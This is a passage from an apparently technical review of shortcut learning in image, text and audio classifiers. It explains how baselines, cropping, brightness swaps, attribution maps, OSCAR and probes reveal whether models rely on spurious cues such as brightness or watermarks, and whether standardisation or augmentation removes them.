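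The shuffled-label control also corrects for trying many features. Someone who tests 20 useless features on the same 1,000 pictures and reports the best one will get about 53 per cent accuracy on average. Repeating the search with shuffled labels gives about the same accuracy, which shows that the result is no better than chance.

In the example, the network's score of 99 per cent is not good evidence that it recognises mugs, because a rule based only on brightness scores 97 per cent. We can't tell from these scores how much the network relies on brightness or shape. It might have used shape for every picture, or brightness plus some other cue.

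The 30 test pictures that the threshold gets wrong are worth keeping. The network makes only 10 mistakes on the whole test set, so it gets at least 20 of those 30 right and can't be using that threshold alone. Thirty pictures are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that it would help to collect more dark bowls and light mugs.

A low baseline score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a dataset can contain a shortcut that the baseline misses. In the earlier example where the offset covers only the top half of each picture, a threshold on mean intensity would be right just 51 per cent of the time. A baseline that uses the mean of each cell in a coarse grid would detect this offset, but the cell means also carry some information about the object's shape, so a high score would be harder to interpret.

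### Pictures without the object

To use cropping, a tester needs to know which parts of a picture don't contain the object, but doesn't have to guess what the cue is. Lior Shamir, a computer scientist, used this method on face recognition datasets in 2008. In a 2015 study, Model and Shamir cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each picture in several object recognition datasets. According to *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), classifiers did better than chance on these pieces in every dataset the study tested.

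Erukude (2024) repeated the test with VGG16, a standard convolutional network, in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, a thesis that Shamir supervised. Erukude trained the network on the top left 20 by 20 pixels of each picture. In a separate test, Erukude cut whole pictures into square tiles as small as a single pixel and shuffled the tiles.

| Dataset | Test pictures | Whole picture | Corner | Shuffled pixels | Shuffled 16 × 16 tiles | Chance |
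|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet) | 1,904 | 59% | 17% | 10% | 28.4% | 10% |
| Natural Images (seven classes) | 709 | 85% | 27.6% | 40.5% | 36.3% | 14.3% |
| Lung scans (four diagnoses) | 224 | 70% | 44% | 38% | 44% | 25% |
| COIL-20 (twenty objects on a turntable) | 140 | 100% | 27.8% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Yale Faces (fifteen people) | 90 | 70% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 9% | 6.7% |
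| Caltech 20 (twenty classes) | 368 | 36.6% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 14.1% | 5% |

The corner results are the most convincing, especially for COIL-20. A fixed camera photographed each object as it turned, so the corner should contain no information about the object. The network still classified about 39 of 140 corners correctly, compared with 7 expected from guessing. In Imagenette and Natural Images, a corner may show sky or grass, which is context rather than a fault in the recording.

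Shuffling is harder to interpret. Erukude treats any accuracy above chance as a sign of bias, but shuffled pixels keep the object's colours as well as the background's, so a picture of an aeroplane against the sky would still look different from one of a flower. Larger tiles also keep texture and small parts of the object. Some of the differences from chance are also small. The 9 per cent accuracy for Yale Faces with 16 × 16 tiles is 8 pictures out of 90, compared with 6 for guessing, and accuracy for Imagenette with shuffled pixels was exactly at chance.

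Blacking out the object instead of cropping the background can introduce a new bias, because the size and shape of the black rectangle can indicate what it hides. *Noise or Signal* (2020) points out that an earlier study of backgrounds introduced such a bias by adding large black rectangles to all its pictures.

### Transforming the pictures

Erukude also looked for a way to tell context from recording noise when no blank background is available. A *Fourier transform* represents a picture as a sum of waves. A *wavelet transform* uses short patterns, each with a position and a scale. A *median filter* removes speckle by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

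The Fourier transform lowered accuracy on all six datasets, so Erukude judged it unhelpful for this purpose. The wavelet transform seemed to separate the datasets. It lowered accuracy on whole pictures from 59 to 50 per cent for Imagenette and from 85 to 73 per cent for Natural Images, but left it at 100 per cent for COIL-20 and raised it from 70 to 80 per cent for Yale Faces. The median filter lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on Imagenette and Natural Images and did not change it on COIL-20 and Yale Faces. Erukude concluded that such transforms remove context from natural pictures and bring out hidden noise in pictures taken under controlled conditions.

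This evidence is weak. The rise for Yale Faces amounts to only 9 pictures, and COIL-20 could not have risen above 100 per cent. The largest rise on corners, from 44 to 56 per cent for the lung scans, became a fall to 33 per cent when Erukude applied a median filter before the wavelet transform. A transform can only make existing information about the class easier to learn, which could happen with the intended feature as well as with noise.

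### Articles without their text

The same approach works for text. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles, on which models routinely score above 98 per cent. All the real articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged.

Verma first discarded the text and kept only a field naming each article's subject. A simple classifier then got every test article right. The real articles had the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while the fake ones had six other subjects, so the field alone determined the answer. Counting the subjects in each class would have revealed this without training a model.

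Removing that field did not fix the dataset. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2 per cent of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 19.4 per cent of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicates, but the F1 score of a logistic regression on the text fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. After Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words, the score was still 0.926. The deleted words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "featured", which are typical of web pages. Verma concludes that the shortcut is the register of the text rather than any single word.

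A model needed very few examples to learn this style. With 543 training articles, 2 per cent of the total, the F1 score was already 0.933. Verma recommends this *small-sample baseline* as a routine check, because judging whether a claim is true should take more than a few hundred examples. This test is weaker than the one using the subject field, since a task that is easy without a shortcut would also need few examples. When Verma ran the procedure with shuffled labels, the AUC was 0.497, so the high scores did not come from an error in the program.

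Whether a test exposes a shortcut also depends on how the data are split. Training on older articles and testing on newer ones hardly changed the scores, because the publishers' styles had not changed. Verma then split the articles by subject and adjusted for the different share of fakes in the new test. The best simple classifier's F1 score fell from 0.991 to 0.943, and that of DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, fell from 0.999 to 0.689. The training and test sets have to differ in whatever the shortcut depends on, as they do when whole blocks of brain recordings are held out.

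Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of 1,267 short political statements. The models' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". The statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so the change of format may explain part of this failure.

An older test of the same kind comes from *natural language inference*, in which a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A *hypothesis-only baseline* is a model that takes only the hypothesis as input. It should do no better than guessing, because nobody can tell whether "the man is asleep" follows from a sentence they haven't read. Verma cites two studies, by Gururangan and colleagues and by Poliak and colleagues, in which such models did far better than chance. This can happen if the people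 who write the examples use words such as "not" more often in contradictions.

### Reversing a cue on purpose

A check that takes more work is to add a suspected cue to the data and see how strongly a model responds. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues did this with the ASVspoof recordings in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (2023). They altered all the training recordings of one class, for example by adding noise, and left the other class alone. In the test data, they altered either the same class or the opposite one.

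The table gives equal error rates for two detectors. The first is a Gaussian mixture model, an older statistical method, which had an error rate of 7.92 per cent on the original data. The second is AASIST, a newer neural network. Sahidullah and colleagues tested it in the same way, with extra distortions during training to make it more robust. In each pair, the first number is the error rate when genuine speech was altered in training, and the second is the rate when fakes were altered.

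| Alteration | Mixture model, same class | Mixture model, reversed | AASIST, same class | AASIST, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00 / 0.00 | 99.99 / 97.85 | 0.88 / 0.52 | 35.96 / 36.03 |
| White noise | 0.00 / 0.01 | 99.98 / 99.99 | 0.22 / 0.01 | 99.82 / 99.95 |
| Random loudness | 7.61 / 7.83 | 8.44 / 9.00 | 2.20 / 1.32 | 7.79 / 9.88 |
| Silences set to zero | 2.40 / 0.57 | 81.67 / 90.53 | 1.33 / 0.56 | 1.90 / 27.06 |
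| Coarser encoding (µ-law) | 0.41 / 0.38 | 78.79 / 82.02 | 1.98 / 1.62 | 2.26 / 1.64 |

Both detectors were almost perfect when noise marked the same class in training and testing, but almost always wrong when it marked the opposite class in testing. An error rate near 100 per cent means that a detector still separates the classes but swaps their labels.

Loudness is the closest parallel to brightness, and it had the least effect on the mixture model. But Shim and colleagues set each altered recording to a random loudness within an 18-decibel range, so the altered class had no single loudness that a detector could learn. Making one class louder by a fixed amount would be a fairer test of a constant offset.

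These experiments show what would happen if the data contained a cue, but not whether a cue is present. They require retraining a detector for each alteration and class, so they are worth running mainly when a baseline that takes less compute has given reason to suspect a cue.

### Available but not used

A strong baseline proves only that a cue is available, not that a particular model relies on it. Sahidullah and colleagues trained two speech detectors, a mixture model and AASIST, on the original recordings, in which silence was a known cue, and altered only the test recordings. Setting the silences in genuine recordings to zero raised the mixture model's error rate from 7.9 to 87.2 per cent. Doing the same to the fakes lowered it to 1.8 per cent. AASIST's error rate stayed below 2 per cent in both tests. The mixture model may have treated any unfamiliar sound as fake, but AASIST evidently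 did not depend on the silences.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, call a cue a shortcut only if it is linked to the label in the training data and the model's internal representation contains it. They compared two versions of a detector trained on the same recordings, but trimmed some of the silences for one version. Adding four seconds of silence to the end of every test recording raised the ordinary version's *detection cost*, a weighted measure of its errors, from 0.004 to about 0.18. The other version's cost fell from 0.20 to about 0.16. That version relied less on silence but was much less accurate before the silence was added.

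Despite this objection, the original score doesn't show that the network used shape. The developer needs other evidence, either from a test on shifted data or from examining the trained model.

### Cues that nobody thought to check

A dataset can pass every baseline tried and still contain a shortcut that none of them tests for. Sahidullah and colleagues accept that someone who knows the field has to choose which features to measure and which alterations to try. They expect that a fully automatic search for shortcuts would need stronger assumptions.

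*The Watermark Shortcut* describes a recent cue, the watermark that some speech generators now add to their output so that others can identify it as synthetic. If the fakes in a training set have watermarks and the human recordings don't, a detector can learn to look for the watermark. In one experiment, adding the watermark to real voices raised a detector's equal error rate from 16 to 75 per cent, and a fake could escape detection once its watermark was removed. Measuring loudness, noise and silence might not reveal this cue.

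## How can a trained model be checked for a shortcut?

In the invented example from the last section, a network told mugs from bowls with 99 per cent accuracy, and a threshold on brightness reached 97 per cent on the same pictures. A tester can find out whether the network relies on brightness by changing only the brightness of the test pictures and seeing whether the network's answers change.

### Turning the brightness up and down

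The simplest version is to add the same constant $c$ to every pixel of every test picture, for many values of $c$, and plot how often the model gives each label. Suppose the mugs again have mean intensities between 90 and 110 and the bowls between 130 and 150. A classifier that answers "bowl" above a mean of 120 gives that label to half the pictures when $c = 0$. The share starts to rise once $c$ passes 10, when the lightest mugs cross the threshold, and reaches 100 per cent when $c$ is about 30. The plot is flat for a classifier that uses only shape.

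The line for the brightness rule is also flat between −10 and 10, so a test with only small shifts would miss a model that depends entirely on brightness. The shifts should be about as large as the difference in brightness between the classes.

In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) ran this test on Fashion-MNIST. They first proved that adding a constant to every pixel gives a set of pictures a new average brightness with less total squared change than any other method. They then trained a small convolutional network to 91 per cent accuracy and shifted the test pictures in 21 steps from dark to bright, clipping any pixel value that left the permitted range.

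The strongest brightening changed almost 20 per cent of the network's labels, while darkening changed few. When the pictures were brighter, the network labelled fewer of them as sandals or sneakers and more as ankle boots, bags or trousers. Monteiro and Loubes suggest that brightening makes details such as a bag's handle clearer. But they counted labels without comparing them with the true classes, so the extra "bag" labels could be mistakes.

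These results don't show that the network had learned a brightness shortcut. Brightening a Fashion-MNIST picture by adding a constant turns its black background grey, which the network never saw in training. Darkening leaves the background black, because negative pixel values are clipped to zero. This probably explains much of the difference between the effects of brightening and darkening.

### Unfamiliar pictures or a broken shortcut?

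Exchanging brightness between the classes reduces this problem, as does shuffling it in a test of randomised accuracy. If each mug gets the mean intensity of a bowl and each bowl that of a mug, a model that classifies by brightness alone will get every picture wrong, while one that classifies by shape will be unaffected. Belrose and colleagues' mean-swapping is a pixel-by-pixel version of this exchange.

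A mug as light as a bowl is still a new combination, so it helps to have a second model that never had the shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made such a comparison with 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. For some networks, they darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. For others, they darkened and lightened equal shares of both classes, or gave all pictures the same distribution of lightness. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

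| Lightness in the training pictures | Test: predicts the class | Test: varies, unrelated to the class | Test: same distribution in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the class | 0.968 | 0.643 | 0.870 |
| Varies, unrelated to the class | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| Same distribution in all | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.898 |

Networks that had never seen darkened or lightened pictures scored only about 0.02 lower on them, so unfamiliar brightness alone had little effect. Networks trained with the shortcut scored 0.32 lower when brightness no longer predicted the class.

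The same networks still scored 0.870 when all the pictures had the same distribution of lightness, so they had learned a good deal about animals and vehicles. But misleading lightness often overrode what they had learned. A test that only removed the lightness cue would have made the problem look much milder than a test that broke the cue's link to the class.

### Mapping something that has no location

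Changing the brightness works only if the tester already suspects brightness. An *attribution map* is supposed to help when the tester has no particular shortcut in mind. It scores each pixel by how much that pixel contributed to the model's answer, and displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

One common method multiplies each pixel's value by the model's sensitivity to that pixel. For the brightness rule, the output is

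$$f(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i - 120,$$

and the score of pixel $i$ is $x_i/d$. The map is therefore a faint copy of the photograph. A pale bowl on a grey table stands out in the map, and a viewer could easily conclude that the model had recognised the bowl. If the method shows only the sensitivities, every pixel gets the same score, $1/d$, and the map is blank.

The map also depends on how the pixels are coded. Suppose the software stores 0 for white and 255 for black, so that each value becomes $x_i' = 255 - x_i$. The same rule is now

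$$f = 135 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i'.$$

It gives the same answer for every picture, but the dark pixels now have the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

A real network combines brightness with the outputs of many filters, so its saliency map may look speckled or follow edges. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, point out that even a clear map shows where the important pixels are, but not whether their colour, texture or intensity mattered. Maps work better for a cue with a fixed location, such as a watermark, though they can mislead there too.

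### Watermarks that predicted nothing

Clark and colleagues tested networks for a shortcut using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, and a third set had no watermarks. The AUC of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, which shows that they had used it.

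The researchers then made maps with five popular attribution methods. For each map, they divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, whichever set the network had trained on. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. When the researchers compared the two training sets that contained watermarks, whether the watermark had predicted the class explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

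The maps largely reflected the watermark's brightness and sharp edges. A simple edge filter, applied to the pictures without any network, also picked out the watermark. The ratios were highest for networks trained on pictures without watermarks. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may respond to them because it has to correct for their effect on the pixels underneath, but this cannot explain the ratios for networks trained without them.

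When the researchers reversed the coding so that dark pixels had the large values, the networks were as accurate as before. Two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and a third method did so for networks that had trained with watermarks. The other two still gave it more importance.

In the experiment with lightness, four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, largely regardless of the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures for networks trained with the shortcut, as a useful detector should.

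Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against a class. In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) found that the signs contain much of the information about the model. When they scrambled all the trained values in a classifier, its signed maps had no correlation with the original ones, but the sizes of the scores still correlated at 0.33 to 0.35. Signed maps may reveal more than the watermark experiment suggests. A bright patch over a watermark is a reason to edit the picture and test again, but it still doesn't prove that the model relies on the watermark.

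### Horses, aeroplanes and rocks

The best-known success combined maps with such edits. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared an older type of image classifier with a neural network on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 80 and 82 per cent. To make the maps, the researchers divided a model's output backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input had contributed, until they reached the pixels.

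For some horse pictures, the older classifier's map highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. In the researchers' examples, removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and adding one to a picture of a sports car made the classifier label it a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network. These edits are much stronger evidence than the map that the older classifier relied on the tag, since a tag might stand out in a map even if the classifier didn't rely on it.

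Inspecting thousands of maps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also shrank the maps and used a computer to group similar ones. The horse maps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

The grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when looking through its maps. They had made pictures square by repeating the border pixels to extend the edges. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Plain padding has no sharp edges, so it is less likely that the map was simply following the outlines in a picture.

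Grouping the maps works best when a cue stays in the same place. Hinns and Martens placed handwritten digits in different corners and found that the maps grouped by corner instead of by digit. In their alternative, the counterfactual frequency table, a program divides each picture into named parts, such as "rock" or "tree", then blurs, recolours or replaces one part at a time. The table records how often editing each part changes the model's answer.

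On digits with a different background colour for each class, recolouring the background always changed the model's answer. Another network was 99.4 per cent accurate on its training pictures but only 21.4 per cent on test pictures with different surroundings. This drop revealed a problem, and the table helped to identify the cause. In photographs of people climbing, blurring the rocks accounted for 46.2 per cent of the edits that changed the network's answer.

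The method was less decisive with a rare cue. Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10 per cent of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras. Editing the watermark changed the model's answer for 1.2 per cent of all pictures, while editing trees changed it for 5.3 per cent. When they counted only the pictures in which the program had detected each part, the watermark came first at 24.5 per cent, closely followed by banners (23.8 per cent) and rocks (21.7 per cent). They had also told the program to look for watermarks. Overall brightness would not appear in such a ranking unless the tester included an edit to the whole picture.

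### The dark edge of the leopard pictures

Tongloy and Jomtarak found a brightness cue that did have a location. They were developing image classifiers for quantum and optical hardware, and trained them in simulation on 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the ten largest object classes of Caltech-101, an older photograph collection. In these classifiers, a class's measured probability minus its probability under random guessing is exactly the sum of contributions from the inputs. The researchers call these contributions evidence.

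Replacing pixels tests whether those with the most evidence matter to a classifier. When the 5 per cent of pixels with the most evidence were replaced with the picture's average colour, one classifier's accuracy fell from 73.0 to 8.7 per cent. Replacing random pixels reduced it only to 70.6 per cent.

In another of their classifiers, the evidence for "leopard" lay along the top edge of the picture. The leopard photographs had a dark frame, and their top row had a mean brightness of 50, compared with 88 in the row below and 150 in the top row of other classes. In a typical leopard picture, 89 per cent of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel border that covers 23 per cent of the area.

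The researchers then blanked the border by setting it to each picture's mean. Accuracy on leopards dropped to 10 per cent (3 of 30 pictures), and accuracy on all 300 test pictures fell from 62 to 47 per cent. Leopards can account for at most 27 of the roughly 45 additional mistakes, so the classifier must have made some on other classes, either because it used their borders too or because a blank border was unfamiliar.

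Finally, they trimmed 4 per cent from every side of the original pictures, which removed the frame, and trained the same design again. The border's share of the leopard evidence fell to 17 per cent, less than its share of the area, and the evidence moved to the animals' bodies and legs. Overall accuracy was about the same as before, at 63.7 per cent, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. The second training run also used random crops, which may have helped move the evidence away from the edge.

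The researchers describe their later results on this dataset as exploratory because they had noticed the dark edge in maps of test pictures and then kept the same test set after trimming. However, the training pictures confirm that the shortcut was real. Their top rows have the same difference in brightness, and the border contained 98 per cent of the net evidence in a typical leopard picture, compared with 45 per cent for the next highest class.

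### Comparing the maps of three models

If maps partly reflect whatever stands out in a picture, comparing several models on the same pictures may cancel some of that effect. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) developed such a method, OSCAR, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. It compares the model being checked with a reference model trained for the same task on balanced data and a third model trained to recognise the suspected cue.

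OSCAR divides the pictures into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each model. Let $r_{tc}$ be the correlation between the rankings of the tested model and the cue model, and let $r_{tb}$ and $r_{cb}$ be their correlations with the balanced model. The *partial correlation* measures the agreement between the tested model and the cue model that the balanced model does not account for:

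$$r_{tc \cdot b} = \frac{r_{tc} - r_{tb}\,r_{cb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{cb}^2)}}.$$

In one test, the task was to recognise blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in the training set were women while nearly all the others were men. The researchers built similar links between sex and disease into the training sets of chest X-rays and brain scans. With these strong shortcuts, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

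The researchers suggest that the cue is concentrated in certain parts of the face but spread across the chest in X-rays, for example in the shadow of breast tissue. Their results from trying to suppress the cue fit this explanation. When they reduced the influence of the shortcut regions inside a ResNet50 and increased that of the task regions, its accuracy on the worst-performing group of faces rose from 21 to 75 per cent. The same adjustments in the wrong places had almost no effect on average. For the X-rays, the correctly placed adjustments raised worst-group accuracy only from 26 to 30 per cent.

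OSCAR needs roughly aligned pictures and a label for the suspected cue, so it cannot discover an unknown cue. It also combines all the pictures into one ranking, which can hide a cue that affects only some of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the three models on each picture separately and sorts the results into eight groups per dataset. In one group of faces, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures, although its overall accuracy was about 87 per cent.

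The researchers chose to display the groups with the most errors, but the groups also helped predict errors on other pictures. They formed groups using half of each test set, then used them to rank the pictures in the other half by risk of error. In all five datasets, the riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

Masking gave weaker support to the shortcut maps. In pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, hiding the regions that the maps linked to the task lowered one network's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Hiding the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points. But in most tests across the five datasets, hiding those regions failed to narrow the gap between the best and worst groups, which it should have done if the maps had isolated the shortcut.

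Achara and colleagues warn that masked pictures differ from the ones a network was trained on. They also note that differences in staining, scanners and colour calibration may be spread across the whole picture, which makes them hard to mask. Uniform brightness is hard to mask for the same reason.

### Represented but not used

Another approach is to look for the cue inside the network with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the output of one of the network's layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov used one in their test of digits and photographs, and showed that a network can retain information that its predictions don't depend on.

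Suppose the last layer describes a picture by a list of numbers $h = h_0 + m u$, where $m$ is the mean intensity, $u$ is a fixed direction, and $h_0$ contains everything else. The network's output is

$$w^\top h = w^\top h_0 + m\,w^\top u.$$

A probe may be able to recover $m$ whatever the weights $w$ are, but if $w^\top u = 0$, changing $m$ has no effect on the output.

In their own models, Achara and colleagues found this gap between what a network represents and what it uses. A probe could read a person's gender with an AUC of 0.982 from a ResNet50 trained on the most biased set of faces, and 0.972 from one trained on balanced data, although the balanced network was much more accurate on its worst group. For the same design on chest X-rays, the AUCs were 0.924 and 0.909. The difference was larger for a second design, at 0.877 and 0.758, so a probe's AUC is sometimes a hint that a network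 uses a shortcut.

A 2023 paper by Brown and colleagues introduced shortcut testing, a method for checking medical models. It found that models often encode a patient's age or sex, but that this doesn't always lead to unfair predictions. To show that a model uses a cue, a tester has to change the cue, or change how strongly the model represents it, and measure the effect on the model's answers.

### Choosing a test

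| Question | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on overall brightness? | Exchange brightness between classes and compare with a model trained without the shortcut | The tester must already suspect brightness |
| Has it also learned something else? | Give all pictures the same brightness | The other feature may be another shortcut |
| Where might an unknown local cue be? | Group the attribution maps | Conspicuous details can stand out even if the model does not rely on them |
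| Does the model rely on a particular local cue? | Remove the cue, and add it to pictures of another class | The edited pictures may be unfamiliar |
| Does it use the same regions as a model trained on the cue? | OSCAR | It needs labels for the cue and aligned pictures |
| Does the model represent the cue? | Probe its internal layers | The answers may not depend on it |

The first test for the network that tells mugs from bowls should be to exchange the brightness of the mug and bowl pictures. If accuracy stays near 99 per cent, the network doesn't depend on overall brightness. If it falls close to zero, brightness decides almost every answer, and a test with all the pictures at one brightness can show whether the network has learned anything else. The exchange would not reveal every shortcut. For example, a speck of dust on the lens during the bowl session would still be in every bowl picture.

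## Does removing the brightness difference solve the problem?

If a network relies on a difference in brightness between mugs and bowls, the obvious remedy is to remove the difference and retrain the network. Standard practice may already do this. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen argues that a network is now much less likely to learn average brightness alone than it was in the 1960s. Developers standardise their pictures and randomly vary the brightness during training. Convolutions favour edges, most networks are pretrained on large and varied collections, and routine diagnostics would expose a network that only measured light. Branwen offers this as a guess about the networks of 2017, and later experiments support parts of it.

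### Whose average?

Most developers calculate one mean and one standard deviation for the whole dataset and apply them to every picture. If the mugs average about 100 and the bowls about 140, the dataset's mean is 120. Subtracting it moves the mugs to −20 and the bowls to +20, so the gap is still 40 levels and a threshold at zero separates the classes. Dividing every picture by the same standard deviation rescales the gap but doesn't remove it.

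The alternative is to use each picture's own mean $m$. If a camera adds $c$ to every pixel, the mean also rises by $c$, and

$$(x_i + c) - (m + c) = x_i - m.$$

Subtracting the picture's own mean $m$ cancels the offset, whatever its size. A longer exposure multiplies every pixel by some factor $k$, and dividing by the picture's own standard deviation $s$ cancels that too, because $(kx_i - km)/(ks) = (x_i - m)/s$. Branwen's first reason therefore holds when each picture is standardised separately, but not for the more common kind of standardisation.

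*RxRx1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on 125,510 microscope images of human cells. The laboratory produced the images in 51 batches, at least a week apart. A network had to identify which of 1,138 genetic treatments the cells had received, using images from batches left out of its training.

| Source of the mean and standard deviation | Accuracy on new batches |
|---|---|
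| The whole dataset | 60.8% |
| All images in the same batch | 68.6% |
| All images on the same plate | 73.4% |
| The image itself | 75.1% |

Every batch contained every treatment, so a batch's brightness did not predict the label, and the gain of 14 points doesn't show that standardisation removed a shortcut. The researchers think the gain came from the images' uniform background, which takes up more of some images than others. After standardisation, a simple classifier could still identify the batch from the network's features 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing.

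Developers face the same choice inside a network, where some layers rescale the output of others. Batch normalisation uses averages from the training data, while layer and group normalisation use only the current picture. In *On Sensitivity and Robustness of Normalization Schemes to Input Distribution Shifts* (2023), Madaan, Sodickson and colleagues tested these methods on knee scans with simulated scanner faults. Layer and group normalisation gave an AUC up to 8 points higher than batch normalisation when brightness varied unevenly across the scan, and 10 to 15 points higher with strong noise. The faults had no link to the diagnosis, so the results show how the methods handle unfamiliar brightness, not whether they prevent shortcut learning.

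Standardisation can also do harm. In *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025) used tissue images in which most channels show the amount of one protein. Scaling each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 lowered a standard network's accuracy on four cell types from 88 to 59 per cent. Clipping the most extreme values first brought it back to 73 per cent. They suspect that a few very large values had squeezed all the others into a tiny range, and the partial recovery fits this explanation. But they also defined the cell types by protein levels, so brightness was probably part of the intended feature, and developers need to know that it is irrelevant to their task before they remove it.

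### An offset on a tenth of the picture

Subtracting a picture's own mean fully removes an offset only if the offset is the same across the whole picture. Suppose a stray reflection adds 4 grey levels to the same tenth of every bowl picture. This raises each picture's mean by 0.4, so subtracting the mean leaves an offset of +3.6 in that tenth and −0.4 everywhere else.

More generally, let an offset $\delta$ cover a share $q$ of the $d$ pixels. The squared differences between the class averages add up to $qd\delta^2$ before the subtraction. Afterwards they add up to

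$$qd\,(1-q)^2\delta^2 + (1-q)d\,q^2\delta^2 = q(1-q)\,d\,\delta^2.$$

The accuracy of the best linear rule therefore changes from

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{qd}}{2\sigma}\right) \quad\text{to}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{q(1-q)d}}{2\sigma}\right).$$

For the reflection, this is a fall from about 99.8 to 99.6 per cent. Accuracy falls to chance only when $q = 1$.

Removing the brightness difference makes the shortcut much harder to detect but only slightly weaker. A threshold on mean intensity classifies about 81 per cent of the original pictures correctly, but only 50 per cent after the subtraction, so this test no longer reveals the problem. Training would still find the patch early. By the earlier eigenvalue calculation, gradient descent learns the patch about 9 times faster than any other pattern before the subtraction and about 8 times faster afterwards. It is therefore better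 to run a trivial-feature baseline before standardising the pictures.

Even a brightness change that affects the whole picture can leave traces after correction. Pixel values stop at 255, so a long exposure turns the palest areas into flat patches of white, which stay flat after standardisation. If the developer subtracts each picture's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, an exposure 1.4 times as long still gives 1.4 times the contrast.

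Differences in noise can remain after both steps. Suppose the camera's electronics add noise of 5 levels at either exposure, while the variation in the scene is 50 levels in the mug pictures and 70 in the bowl pictures. After standardisation, the noise is about 0.10 in the mug pictures and 0.07 in the bowl pictures. A network could measure this difference on the plain grey table.

Other corrections have had similar problems. Filtering left traces of the block in the brain recordings, masking did not hide the source of the X-rays, and QLEACE created a new shortcut.

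### Changing the brightness at random

Branwen's second reason is *augmentation*, which means altering the training pictures at random. The software can vary the brightness by adding a new constant to a picture each time the network trains on it, so some bowls become dark and some mugs light. If the constants have a standard deviation of 40, the brightness threshold that separated the mugs and bowls perfectly is right only about 69 per cent of the time on the altered pictures. Shape is as reliable as before, so the network can now improve its accuracy by learning it. Brightness would become useless only if the changes were much larger than the gap between the classes, and changes that large would turn many pixels pure black or white.

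Augmentation also doesn't remove the reflection cue. It adds the same constant to every pixel, so the patch still stands out from its surroundings. A rule that subtracts the average of the surroundings from the average of the patch is right 99.6 per cent of the time, however strong the augmentation. The developer would have to brighten and darken regions separately to protect against this cue, which requires suspecting that a region is the problem.

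Augmentation seems to reduce traces of the camera in real networks. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues examined 47 pretrained image networks in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). They trained linear classifiers to predict camera settings, including exposure and the sensor's sensitivity to light, from each network's output. They masked 95 per cent of each photograph to limit what the classifiers could learn from its subject, and used different photographers for training and testing. The classifiers still did well above chance. A pretrained network may therefore represent exposure before anyone trains it on mugs and bowls.

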